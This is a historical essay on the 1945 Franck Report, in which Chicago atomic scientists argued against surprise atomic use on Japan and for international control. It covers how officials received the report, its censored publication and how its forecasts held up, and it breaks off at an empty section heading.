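# The 1945 Franck Report and its use as a precedent for AI risk

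## What was the Franck Report, and what did it argue?

The Franck Report was a secret memorandum, dated June 11, 1945, in which seven scientists working on the American atomic bomb advised their government against a surprise atomic attack on Japan. The physicist James Franck chaired the committee that wrote it. The report proposed exploding a bomb in front of witnesses in an uninhabited place before any use against a city. Its larger aim was international control, an agreement backed by inspections under which an international body would limit every country's nuclear weapons. Writers on the risks of AI now cite the report as a case of technical experts warning a government about a technology they had helped to build.

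### The bomb and the Chicago laboratory

A fission bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a large enough mass of this fissile material, the chain reaction takes about a millionth of a second. The hard part in the 1940s was getting the material. Uranium-235 makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium, and separating it from the common form, uranium-238, required enormous plants. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so the Americans had to make it from uranium-238 in a reactor and then extract it chemically.

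Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in December 1938, and physicists who had fled Hitler feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Two of them, Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner, drafted the August 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt. The American effort grew into the Manhattan Project, a secret wartime programme under General Leslie Groves. It produced fissile material at Oak Ridge and Hanford and designed the bomb at Los Alamos, in a laboratory led by J. Robert Oppenheimer. In recollections published by the Academy of Achievement, the chemist Glenn Seaborg described a terrifying period when the scientists thought they were losing the race to Hitler.

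The Metallurgical Laboratory, or Met Lab, was the cover name for the part of the project at the University of Chicago that worked on chain reactions and plutonium production. The physicist Arthur Compton set it up in January 1942, and that December its scientists achieved the first sustained chain reaction, beneath the stands of the university's football field. According to the Department of Energy, the emphasis moved to plutonium production from 1943, many staff left for Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, and morale at Chicago suffered.

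The scientists who stayed in Chicago had time to think because they had largely finished their work by the end of 1944, according to Franck's grandson, the physicist Frank von Hippel (2010). By then the war in Europe had turned against Germany. At Los Alamos the staff were still racing to assemble a weapon. Michael Krepon's *The Franck Report* (2011), published on Arms Control Wonk, attributes the Chicago group's second thoughts to this difference in time and distance. Groves did not share their doubts. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) reports that in March 1945 he recorded an agreement with the undersecretary of war that Germany's defeat would end the race but not the need to go ahead.

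Scientists in Chicago began discussing the future of nuclear technology well before the Franck Report. In November 1944 a Met Lab committee under the metallurgist Zay Jeffries finished a study of the postwar future of "nucleonics", a term for all of nuclear science and technology. Joseph Eilbert (2025), in *Nucleonics*, reads the study mainly as a plan for research and industry, though earlier historians saw in it the first signs of the later case for arms control. Younger scientists also held seminars, despite Army orders to meet only in twos and threes. In March 1945 Szilard wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt, warning that an enemy could smuggle bombs into American cities by truck and detonate them later. Roosevelt died on April 12 without seeing it.

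After Roosevelt's death, Secretary of War Henry Stimson formed the Interim Committee to advise on atomic policy, including use of the bomb. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) counts eight members, mostly senior officials. They included Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime research, and James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. The physicists Compton, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence advised the committee as its Scientific Panel. On June 1 the committee concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

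### The committee and its draft

Compton briefed the Met Lab staff the next day. Accounts differ on how much he told them. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) says he reported the decision itself, while Byers thinks he told senior staff that the Interim Committee existed but not what it had advised. Byers's version fits the 1945 report better, since the report addresses the Interim Committee as if it had not yet made up its mind. Within days Franck was chairing the Committee on Political and Social Problems, and on June 5 he wrote a first draft. It already said that other great nations could do what the United States had done, in about the same number of years, if they put in the effort.

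Franck was 62 and had shared a Nobel Prize for experiments on how electrons lose energy in collisions with atoms. In the First World War he had served in Germany's poison-gas programme, at the front and then in Berlin, where he tested gas masks on himself. In 1933 he resigned his professorship in public protest against the Nazi laws that dismissed Jewish officials, although as a veteran he could have claimed an exemption. When Compton asked him to head the Met Lab's chemistry division, Franck agreed on the condition that, if the bomb became ready and no other country had built one first, he could put his views on its use to someone at the highest level of government. Compton promised him this, and the memorandum of June 1945 was partly Franck's way of acting on that promise.

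The other six were Szilard, who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction; Seaborg, a co-discoverer of plutonium; Eugene Rabinowitch, a chemist who had worked with Franck in Göttingen; Donald Hughes, a nuclear physicist; J. C. Stearns, a physicist who was then the laboratory's director; and J. J. Nickson, a physician who looked after radiation safety. At least three of the seven were not physicists, though writers often describe the whole group that way. An edited text that circulated after the war, *The "Franck Report"* (1945), lists T. Hogness where the original lists Stearns.

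Rabinowitch drafted the report. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the original typescript of Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, quotes Rabinowitch's later statement that the emphasis on not using the bomb in Japan came from Franck and Szilard. Early drafts dealt almost entirely with postwar control of atomic energy. The final text still puts postwar control first and bases its advice about Japan on an argument about the arms race.

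### A duty to speak

The Franck Report opened by saying that its authors did "not presume to speak authoritatively" on national and international policy. They claimed a right to speak because for five years they had belonged to a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger unknown to the rest of mankind. They argued that people in that position have a duty to urge the government to face the danger.

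The Franck Report then argued that scientists could no longer stand back. When people blamed them for earlier weapons, scientists could answer that others had misused their disinterested discoveries. Franck and his colleagues gave up this defence because nuclear weapons were far more dangerous than any earlier invention. Science had also usually supplied some protection against the weapons it made possible, but scientists could promise none against nuclear weapons. The report said that protection could come only from "the political organization of the world". Until some world authority could rule out war altogether, the next best protection was a specific agreement barring a nuclear arms race.

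The disclaimer at the front of the report applies to only part of the text. The seven scientists had as much authority as anyone on how widely physicists understood fission and how long another country would need to make plutonium. But much of their case rests on judgments about Soviet motives and American public opinion, where they were guessing like other informed citizens.

### Three protections that would fail

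The Franck Report addressed, in turn, three American advantages that an official who doubted the need for an agreement could cite. The United States had the secret of the bomb, its allies controlled most of the known uranium, and its industry was the strongest in the world.

The Franck Report argued that secrecy would fail because the basic facts were common knowledge. British scientists knew nearly everything except certain engineering processes, and the French could catch up quickly. Soviet physicists had understood the principles by 1940 and could retrace the American steps within a few years, however hard the Americans tried to conceal them. Secrecy would be even harder to maintain in peacetime, when project scientists would move to universities and keep working on related problems.

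The Franck Report also argued that relying on a monopoly of uranium would be no safer. Canada, Belgium (in the Congo) and Britain held the largest known deposits, but the old mines of Czechoslovakia lay outside Western control. The Soviet Union was already mining radium, which occurs in uranium ore, and it covered a fifth of the earth's land. The report judged the chance that so large a country had no big uranium reserves too small to base national security on.

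The Franck Report accepted that superior industry would give the United States more and better bombs, but denied that this would make the country safe. A rival who expected to fall behind would be strongly tempted to strike first, especially if he suspected the United States of aggressive plans. He could hide bombs in American cities in advance and explode them all at once, as Szilard had warned in March. The United States would have to retaliate by air, perhaps against a country whose people and factories were spread over a huge territory. This argument runs against the later doctrine of deterrence, because it implies that a large arsenal held by one side can make a surprise attack by the other more likely.

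If there were no agreement, the authors could see one remaining defence, which was to break up the cities. They did the arithmetic. One bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT would destroy about three square miles of a city, and they expected bombs weighing under a ton, each able to destroy more than ten square miles, within a decade. An attacker with ten tons of atomic explosives could then lay waste 500 square miles or more. As things stood, anyone could pick out a hundred blocks of five square miles each whose loss would cripple the country. The government would therefore have to scatter people and factories until no 500 square miles, however an enemy chose them, were worth attacking. (The typescript gives the area of the United States as six million square miles, twice the true figure; the edited version has three million. The argument survives the slip.)

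Franck and colleagues admitted the "staggering difficulties" of such a plan and noted that it would suit the United States worse than countries that were less densely populated or whose governments could order people to move. The plan supported their argument for international control, because anyone who thought such control too hard had to compare it with dispersing Chicago and New York.

### If control is possible, and if it is not

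The Franck Report argued that other nations would find nuclear war as abhorrent as Americans would. Britain, France and the smaller European countries, crowded and industrial, would have no hope in one. The Soviet Union had space to disperse its industry, but it too would dread the sudden loss of Moscow and Leningrad. The report concluded that "only lack of mutual trust, and not lack of desire for agreement" stood in the way of an agreement to prevent nuclear war. Much of the rest of the report depends on this claim, including its argument that how the United States first revealed the bomb might decide whether agreement was possible.

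At this point the Franck Report's argument divides into a proposal to demonstrate the bomb and a case for keeping it hidden. Short accounts usually give only one of these. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, for instance, quotes the proposal for a demonstration and leaves out the case for keeping the bomb hidden.

The Franck Report argued that if international control of atomic weapons was achievable, a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust it required. The attack would deeply shock the Soviet Union, as well as allied and neutral countries. The United States would have secretly prepared, and released without warning, a weapon as indiscriminate as Germany's wartime rockets and a million times more destructive. It would then be asking the world to believe that it wanted such weapons abolished. The report also considered the military benefit doubtful. Ordinary bombing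 would already have reduced Tokyo, Osaka and other large cities mostly to ashes, and the first atomic bombs, small and inefficient, might not break Japan's will or ability to resist. The report granted that sudden use could save American lives, but argued that the loss of confidence abroad might outweigh this.

The Franck Report argued that a demonstration would have the opposite effect. The United States would explode the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of all the United Nations, and could then tell them, "You see what weapon we had but did not use." Seaborg later remembered a proposal to invite Japanese observers, in the hope that the emperor would surrender, but the June 1945 text does not mention them. The report recommended a demonstration chiefly to win the confidence of the countries that would have to sign an agreement. Any effect on the Japanese government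 was secondary.

The Franck Report argued that if international control was out of reach, the case against using the bomb became stronger, "quite independently of any humanitarian considerations". Without an agreement, the first explosion that the world heard about would start an unlimited arms race, and if a race is unavoidable, the country that is ahead should delay its start.

The Franck Report also gave a technical reason for the delay. The Americans had needed about three years to finish a first stage of production, based on separating scarce uranium-235 or using it to make an equal amount of another fissile element. They were about to begin a second stage, turning common uranium and thorium into fissile material, which could yield a substantial stockpile in five or six years. If the bomb stayed hidden until then, other countries would enter the race late and reluctantly, relying on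 guesswork and not knowing for certain that the "thing does work". A demonstration would prove to them that it did, just as an attack would, so in this second case the report warned against a demonstration too.

This advice is in slight tension with their claim that secrecy could not last. The two can be reconciled, because physicists everywhere knew the principles of the bomb but only a successful explosion could prove that it worked. Even so, the delay would help only if rivals were unaware of the project, and von Hippel (2024) points out in *Not just Oppenheimer* that Stalin had started a bomb programme in 1943 based on intelligence about the American and British work. Franck and colleagues had no way of knowing this.

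They noted another weakness in their summary, as an exception. Hiding the bomb would help only if the country used the time to extend its lead, which would take money. If the public would not support the work without seeing what it had produced, delay might be unwise, because enough information would leak out to start other nations' programmes while the American one lacked funds. Continued development in secret might also arouse distrust and make a later agreement harder. The edited version of *The "Franck Report"* discusses this worry at greater length and adds that other nations might already know a good deal, so waiting might gain nothing and lose goodwill.

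The two halves of the argument agree only that surprise use is a bad choice, whether or not international control is possible. An official could therefore reject surprise use without first deciding how far to trust Moscow, but would have to decide that to choose between a demonstration and secrecy. The Franck Report gives no estimate of the odds. It asks that the country's highest political and military leaders weigh the matter, and that policy aim first at agreement. The case against surprise use is also less conclusive than its form suggests. Both halves weigh the lives saved by ending the war sooner against dangers years away, and each time the committee wrote that the dangers "may" outweigh the lives saved.

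### Later use against Japan, and two objections

The Franck Report held that, after a demonstration, the United States could still use the bomb against Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved. Other nations would then share the responsibility. The report suggested that the United States might first give Japan an ultimatum to surrender, or at least to evacuate a certain region before the bomb destroyed it. United Nations approval was a demanding condition in June 1945. The organisation's founding conference had opened only in April. The Soviet Union was a member of the alliance, so the proposal would have given Stalin's government a voice in how the Americans used their own weapon. Szilard set out his moral opposition in a separate document, the Szilard petition of July 17, 1945.

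The Franck Report cited poison gas as evidence that Americans might accept restraint. The United States had large stocks of gas but did not use them, and recent polls showed that the public would disapprove of using it even if it brought victory in the Pacific sooner. The report conceded that the horror of gas was partly irrational, since gas was no more "inhuman" than bombs and bullets. But if people felt this way about gas, they might well object, once they understood atomic weapons, to their own country being the first to use them on civilians. The parallel is weaker than it looks, because governments in that war also held gas back for fear that their enemies would retaliate with it, and in 1945 no other country had an atomic bomb to retaliate with.

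The committee made the comparison again when it answered two objections. One was that scientists had started the project themselves, so it was strange for them to balk at trying the result on the enemy. The committee replied that they had hurried because they feared a German bomb in the hands of a government with no moral restraint. Military censors later inked out the next sentence, which the historian Alex Wellerstein deciphered from the original in the National Archives and discussed in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (2012). In his reading, the committee feared that early unannounced use might lead other nations to see the United States "as a nascent Germany", though he is unsure of the word "nascent". The sentence turns the reply into an accusation because it likens what the United States was about to do to what the scientists had dreaded from Hitler.

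The other objection was that taxpayers had paid for the bomb and would want a return. Groves had a similar worry, and predicted in his record of March 1945 that any hesitation to use the bomb would ruin the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work. The Franck Report answered that the public understood from the example of gas that a country may prepare a weapon for use only in an extreme emergency. Once an agreement was in place, the plants and materials could be used for power production, engineering and making radioactive substances for peaceful use. Franck and his colleagues were thus confident that voters would forgive the money already spent. The exception they made suggests they were much less confident that voters would keep paying for a weapon they had never seen.

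### How much rests on mistrust

Much of the Franck Report's argument does not depend on its premise that only mistrust blocked an agreement. This includes its replies on secrecy, uranium and industry, and its advice to hide the bomb if control proves impossible, which already assumes that no agreement can be reached. The case for a demonstration, however, depends heavily on the premise. If Soviet leaders wanted their own bomb for security or standing, whatever the Americans did with theirs, a demonstration on an island would have given them much the same reason to build one as the destruction of a city. The claim that surprise use would ruin the chances of an agreement would also be weaker, because those chances would already have been small.

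The Franck Report does not consistently treat mutual trust as the only condition for international control. Its discussion of methods also assumes that all sides are willing to give up part of their sovereign rights, and a government can trust its neighbours but still refuse to let foreign inspectors run its mines. The report adds that a paper agreement would not be enough, because no nation could stake its existence on other nations' signatures. On that view, inspection has to replace much of the trust, and the first display of the bomb matters less than whether governments will admit the inspectors.

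There was also reason to doubt that Western leaders wanted an agreement. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, had urged Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 to consider openness with the Soviet Union, and Churchill angrily refused. After Roosevelt's death, Szilard took his March memorandum to Byrnes, the incoming secretary of state, and tried to discuss international control. As Szilard later recalled the meeting, Byrnes thought that American possession of the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable" in Eastern Europe. A statesman who expects to gain from a monopoly has a motive for keeping it that gestures of good faith will not remove. Yet the Franck Report, which Szilard signed shortly after this meeting, attributes the difficulty of reaching an agreement entirely to mistrust.

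## Was the report ignored, and could a demonstration have worked?

The Interim Committee had settled its advice on the bomb before Franck's committee first met, so the Franck Report in effect asked officials to reconsider that advice. They did not ignore it altogether. Compton criticised it in writing, the Scientific Panel rejected the idea of a demonstration, and an aide summarised the report's arguments for Stimson. But the surviving documents contain hardly any reply to its central claim, that a surprise attack would make international control less likely.

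### From Chicago to Washington

On May 31, eleven days before Franck's committee finished its report, the Interim Committee had already discussed a demonstration. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb*, Lawrence suggested that a demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender. Others objected that the bomb might be a dud, that the Japanese might move American prisoners into the area or shoot down the plane, and that the weapon would lose its shock value. The committee settled on an attack without warning against a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. Stimson took this advice to Truman on June 6, four days after Compton's briefing in Chicago.

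Franck travelled to Washington on June 12 to give the report to Stimson in person. One of Stimson's aides told him, falsely, that the secretary was out of town, so Franck left the report with an assistant. Compton attached a covering note. According to Burr's summary in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (2005), Compton urged Stimson to study the report but doubted its recommendations. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes his main complaint, that the committee had left out "the probable net saving of many lives". He added that if the United States did not use the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next one.

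Compton's complaint about lives was not quite fair. Franck and his colleagues had granted that sudden use could save American lives and argued that other losses might outweigh the gain, though they did not estimate either. Compton's point about a warning was more serious, because it treated using the bomb as a way to prevent a later war. But the committee also wanted to show the world what the bomb could do. Compton needed to explain why only an attack would show this clearly enough, and he gives no reason in the quoted passage.

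Compton reportedly took copies of the report to Los Alamos on June 14 for Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence. Two days later the Scientific Panel gave its advice in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). It did not name the Franck Report, but it described colleagues who wanted a "purely technical demonstration" and feared that using the bomb immediately would prejudice later negotiations. Franck's committee had used the same verb, "prejudice", for the effect of surprise use on an agreement. The Panel members felt closer to colleagues who favoured immediate military use. They wrote that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

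The Panel also recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it. Earlier in June, the Interim Committee had wanted to keep the bomb secret until after the attack. On June 21 it reaffirmed its advice to bomb Japan without warning, but it now advised Truman to tell Stalin at their coming conference that the United States was preparing to use a new weapon.

### How far up the report went

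Stimson may never have read the report, but on June 26 George Harrison, his special assistant on the bomb, sent him a memorandum summarising its main arguments. By then the Interim Committee had reaffirmed its decision.

There is no sign that the report reached Truman. *To Demonstrate, or not to Demonstrate?*, the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's summary of an article by Wellerstein, states that nobody told Truman a demonstration was an option. He may have heard a proposal to warn Japan. John McCloy, the assistant secretary of war, later recalled suggesting at a White House meeting on June 18 that the United States tell Japan about the bomb if an assurance about the emperor did not bring surrender. But the minutes mention only "certain other matters", and in another account, McCloy asked why they should not use the bomb.

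Historians disagree about how open the decision still was. According to Burr's survey of their views, Martin Sherwin and Gar Alperovitz hold that Truman made a real choice between kinds of diplomacy and warfare. Barton Bernstein thinks Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb. General Groves had told Truman in April that Japan had always been the expected target. If Bernstein is right, a better or earlier report from Chicago would probably have made little difference.

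On July 25 Truman wrote in his journal that the target would be "a purely military one". In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein takes this as an honest mistake about what the Army was going to bomb, while Bernstein and Richard Frank think Truman may have been deceiving himself. If Wellerstein is right, Truman never weighed a demonstration against destroying a city, because he did not realise he had approved destroying one.

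### The argument officials left unanswered

Much of the Franck Report's forecast would have been familiar to Stimson's circle. In September 1944 Bush and Conant had warned Stimson of an arms race and recommended international inspection. In April 1945 Stimson told Truman that the American monopoly would not last and that the weapon might destroy modern civilisation. The Interim Committee estimated that the United States led the Soviet Union by three to ten years in production plants, and its members generally favoured an agreement with inspections.

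The Franck committee added the argument that the way the bomb first appeared would affect the chances of such an agreement. The Panel dealt with this in one sentence, reporting that supporters of military use thought such use would "improve the international prospects" because they cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon. The Panel did not explain how destroying a Japanese city would make the Soviet Union more willing to accept inspectors.

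Sherwin has pointed out that Franck's committee and Truman's advisers both expected an atomic attack on Japan to shock the Soviet Union. The committee feared that the shock would destroy trust, while Stimson wrote in his diary in May that the bomb might be the "master card" of American diplomacy. On June 6 he and Truman agreed that any nuclear partnership with Moscow would depend on Soviet concessions over Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia and Manchuria. Officials could have asked diplomats or specialists on Russia to compare these rival predictions about Soviet behaviour, but the surviving records of the Interim Committee and the Panel contain no such comparison.

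The Panel also judged the demonstration by whether it would end the war. The Franck Report had recommended one mainly to win the confidence of other governments, and had allowed for an attack on Japan afterwards. The Panel could therefore be right that a demonstration would not end the war without refuting the report's argument. It did not respond to the report's advice to keep the bomb hidden if international control proved impossible.

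### The case against a demonstration

Some of the objections from May 31 do not apply to the demonstration Franck's committee proposed. The Japanese could have shot down the plane or moved prisoners to the site only if the Americans had announced a place within Japan's reach. A desert or an island under American control would have avoided both problems. The risk of a dud also shrank on July 16, when a plutonium bomb exploded in the Trinity test in New Mexico. Even so, a failure in front of invited delegates would have been humiliating.

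The shortage of bombs was harder to overcome. Wellerstein reproduces a telegram that reached Stimson in Germany on July 24. According to the telegram, one plutonium bomb would be ready at about August 6, another at about August 24, perhaps three in September and seven or more in December. One uranium bomb, of a different and untested design, would also be ready in early August. Using one of the two early August bombs for a demonstration would have left the Americans with only one until later in the month. The invasion of Japan was not due until November 1, so they had time to wait for more, but people would have kept dying in the meantime.

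The Target Committee, the officers and scientists who chose the cities, also sought "the greatest psychological effect against Japan", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. They wanted the first use to be spectacular enough for the world to recognise the weapon's importance. A demonstration would have met the second aim, at least in part, but it is more doubtful that it would have frightened Japan's leaders as much as an attack did.

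The Americans destroyed Hiroshima on August 6, and the Soviet Union declared war on Japan at midnight on August 8. Japan's Supreme Council met to discuss terms of surrender within six hours of the declaration. Wellerstein concludes that if the destruction of a city was not enough by itself to make Japan surrender, a harmless demonstration probably would not have been either, though he adds that "one cannot know".

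The timing is suggestive, but it does not cleanly separate the effect of the Hiroshima bombing from that of the Soviet declaration of war. A government learns of a declaration of war at once, but officials in Tokyo needed time to find out what had happened in Hiroshima. When the council met on August 9, its members were reacting to both events.

Historians also disagree about what it would have taken to make Japan surrender. According to Burr, Alperovitz argues that a Soviet declaration of war and a softer demand for surrender would have been enough, and that American officials knew it. Herbert Bix thinks an assurance about the emperor would probably not have brought surrender. Frank cites a July 1945 Allied intelligence estimate that the Japanese army would insist on terms allowing it to rise again, and argues that no Allied government could have accepted such terms. A demonstration was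 therefore unnecessary for ending the war if Alperovitz is right, but probably too weak if Frank is right.

The possibility that a demonstration would not have persuaded Japan to surrender is a serious problem for anyone who claims that one would have spared Hiroshima. It matters less for the Franck Report, because a demonstration that failed to persuade Japan might still have improved relations with other governments. It would also have used one of the few bombs available, and people would have died during the delay.

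### A warning, a poll and a petition

Ralph Bard, the undersecretary of the navy, was a member of the Interim Committee and came to disagree with its advice. In his June 27 *Memorandum on the Use of S-1 Bomb*, Bard (1945) proposed warning Japan two or three days before using the bomb, but he did not ask for a demonstration. He suggested that American envoys meet Japanese representatives on the China coast after the coming Allied conference, describe the bomb and Russia's position, and offer whatever assurances the president chose to give about the emperor. He argued that the United States had little to lose from this plan, that nobody's estimate of its chances was worth much, and that "the only way to find out is to try it out".

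Harrison sent the memorandum to Stimson on June 28. Alperovitz cites evidence that Bard also made his case to Truman, who said he had already examined the question of a warning. Bernstein replies that Bard later denied any such meeting and that the White House appointment logs support his denial.

In July Compton asked Farrington Daniels, then director of the Met Lab, to poll its scientists. Ptak (2008) reports that about 250 were eligible and 150 answered. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) dates the vote to "Thursday afternoon, July 18", but July 18 was a Wednesday. Ptak places the poll before the Trinity test, which would fit Thursday, July 12. The scientists chose among five courses of action.

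| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in the way most effective for bringing prompt surrender at minimum cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
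| 4. Withhold military use, but demonstrate the bomb publicly | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

According to *Unexpected Opposition*, an account on the Atomic Archive website, someone manipulated the figures to suggest that 87 per cent of the scientists favoured military use. That total combines options 1, 2 and 3, so it includes 39 people who wanted Japanese observers to watch a test in America first. Adding options 2, 3 and 4 instead gives 83 per cent who wanted some kind of demonstration.

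Both totals depend on option 2, the most popular and the least clear. A "military demonstration in Japan" could mean an explosion over an empty bay or an attack on a naval base, and a voter might have thought that Hiroshima qualified. The clearest result is that only 15 per cent chose immediate use without a further step. Option 3 was closest to the Franck committee's proposal, though the committee wanted delegates from the United Nations as witnesses. The committee's alternative advice, to hide the bomb if no agreement was possible, resembled option 5, which three voters chose.

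Szilard meanwhile went back to the moral case. On July 3 he asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs in the present phase of the war, and 59 people at the Met Lab signed. He then softened the text to attract more support. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated July 17, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Truman would then decide in the light of "all the other moral responsibilities which are involved". Szilard and 69 others signed this version. The final text does not mention a demonstration, although the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History describes the petition as promoting one.

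Of the other six members of Franck's committee, only Nickson signed Szilard's petition. Franck and Rabinowitch did not sign because they believed the petition would weaken their report. The report had argued from national interest, and a moral appeal from the same laboratory could have made that argument look like a pretext.

The petition fared worse than the report. Military authorities stopped its circulation at Oak Ridge, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to collect signatures, arguing that scientists had no business meddling in politics and knew too little about it. The Panel had likewise disclaimed any "special competence" in political and military problems in the same document that recommended military use.

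Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves did not send it to Stimson's office until August, and an assistant there filed it. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before Hiroshima. Groves later looked for evidence of wrongdoing that he could use to punish Szilard but found none.

### Publication with cuts

The Franck Report stayed secret until after the war. In January 1946 Rabinowitch asked the Manhattan Project to declassify it. He and other Chicago scientists were campaigning for a law to put atomic energy under civilian control, and the officer who relayed the request thought they wanted to show that scientists had raised the political problems before the bombings. The project agreed but required eight changes, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed the altered text in May 1946.

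Wellerstein compared the versions and found that some cuts had a plausible security motive. The censors removed references to thorium, whose supplies Groves had secretly been trying to secure. They also changed "million" to "thousand" where the report called the bomb "a million times more destructive" than a rocket bomb. Wellerstein thinks they did this to avoid hinting at the hydrogen bomb.

Other cuts had no technical justification. The censors deleted the statement that the way the bomb first appeared might be of "fateful importance", and the warning that surprise use might destroy all chance of an international agreement. They also changed a line advising that the decision "should not be left to military tacticians alone" so that it referred to military tactics instead of tacticians. Wellerstein suspects political motives, since Congress was debating domestic control and a government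 committee was preparing a plan for international control. Readers in 1946 could still find the basic argument, though not its most forceful statements, because the list of changes does not remove a summary passage saying that first use would prejudice an agreement.

The deleted sentence likening the United States to "a nascent Germany" stayed unreadable for almost seventy years. When Wellerstein wrote about the censorship in 2012, he could see only a heavy black mark on microfilm. In 2014 he found, in the National Archives, an original on which someone had crossed out the line and typed over it with x's. He inferred the one doubtful word, "nascent", from its length, an "n", and what looks like "ent" at the end.

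### From the committee to the *Bulletin*

Rabinowitch later recalled feeling that the Chicago scientists were "surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall", because their messages to Washington got no reaction. After Hiroshima they no longer had to keep the bomb's existence secret, and they took their case to the public. They formed the Atomic Scientists of Chicago and in 1945 founded the *Bulletin*, which Rabinowitch edited until his death in 1973. In October 1945 he and John Simpson, a young physicist who had signed Szilard's petition, argued in *Life* magazine that scientists had a moral duty to warn the public and policymakers about nuclear weapons.

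The political scientist John Mark Hansen's Atlantic article, *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*, draws on Alice Kimball Smith's 1965 history of the scientists' movement, *A Peril and a Hope*. Hansen describes how the Chicago scientists and their colleagues at other sites lectured, wrote articles and built support for the Atomic Energy Act, which put American nuclear development under a civilian agency. He also credits them with a part in later campaigns for test bans and arms-control agreements. The Franck Report contributed only indirectly, since the scientists had begun organising months before the public could read it. Its influence came mostly through the people who wrote it, above all Rabinowitch, who spent the rest of his life arguing its case in print.

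## Did its forecasts and its plan for international control hold up?

When the *Bulletin* printed the Franck Report in May 1946, one of the report's forecasts was already out of date, and diplomats were about to debate plans for international control. The committee had predicted well what physicists and engineers could do, but its predictions of how governments would behave once they had the bomb were less reliable.

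### The Soviet timetable

The Franck Report predicted that an arms race would begin "not later than the morning after" the United States first revealed the bomb. It said other nations might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to catch up fully if the Americans kept working hard. The United States revealed the bomb at Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union tested its first one four years and three weeks later, on August 29, 1949. The explosion equalled about 20,000 tons of TNT, according to a 1995 New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*.

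In September 1944, Bush and Conant had also predicted that the American lead would last three or four years, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the Atomic Archive website. But many officials disagreed. In 1948 Groves wrote that the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry and skill to come close to the American achievement, and compared the two countries to an oxcart and an automobile. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) notes that the Soviet test a year later surprised most American intelligence and military planners.

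By 1953–55 the Soviet Union had nearly drawn even with the United States in weapon design, but it was far behind in the number of weapons. In November 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusing light nuclei. Soviet scientists tested a 400-kiloton thermonuclear bomb in August 1953 and a more advanced one of 1.6 megatons in November 1955. Later estimates put the 1955 stockpiles at roughly 2,400 American warheads and about 200 Soviet ones.

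### Bigger bombs and the arithmetic of an attack

The committee's worst error was underestimating the power of the first bombs. It expected a bomb equivalent to 20,000 tons of TNT "ten years hence", but the Trinity test reached that scale five weeks later. The error was probably due to the Chicago scientists not having designed the weapon. They assumed a bomb with 20 kilograms of fissile material, of which 6 per cent would split. The Trinity bomb used only about 6 kilograms of plutonium but split a much larger share of it.

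The report's arithmetic was sound given its assumptions. Six per cent of 20 kilograms is 1.2 kilograms, and each kilogram that splits releases about as much energy as 17,000 tons of TNT, which gives roughly 20,000 tons. Ten metric tons of material would make 500 such bombs. At three square miles each, without overlaps or misses, they would destroy 1,500 square miles, so the report's figure of "500 square miles upwards" was a conservative minimum. That figure may instead have assumed a hundred larger bombs, each containing 100 kilograms of material and destroying five square miles, since the report also mentions a hundred blocks of that size.

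Bombs weighing under a ton arrived within ten years, as the committee predicted. The Hiroshima bomb weighed about 9,000 pounds, according to Burr, but the American Mark 7, in service from 1952, weighed about 1,700. Hydrogen bombs were heavier, but they could soon destroy far more than the ten square miles per bomb that the committee predicted (five in its summary). The area destroyed grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the yield. If a 20,000-ton blast destroys three square miles, as the committee estimated, the 1.6-million-ton Soviet bomb of 1955 would have destroyed about 3 × (1,600,000 ÷ 20,000)^(2/3), or 56 square miles. Nine such bombs could have destroyed 500 square miles, so scattering the cities would have offered much less protection than the committee hoped.

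### Uranium and surprise attack

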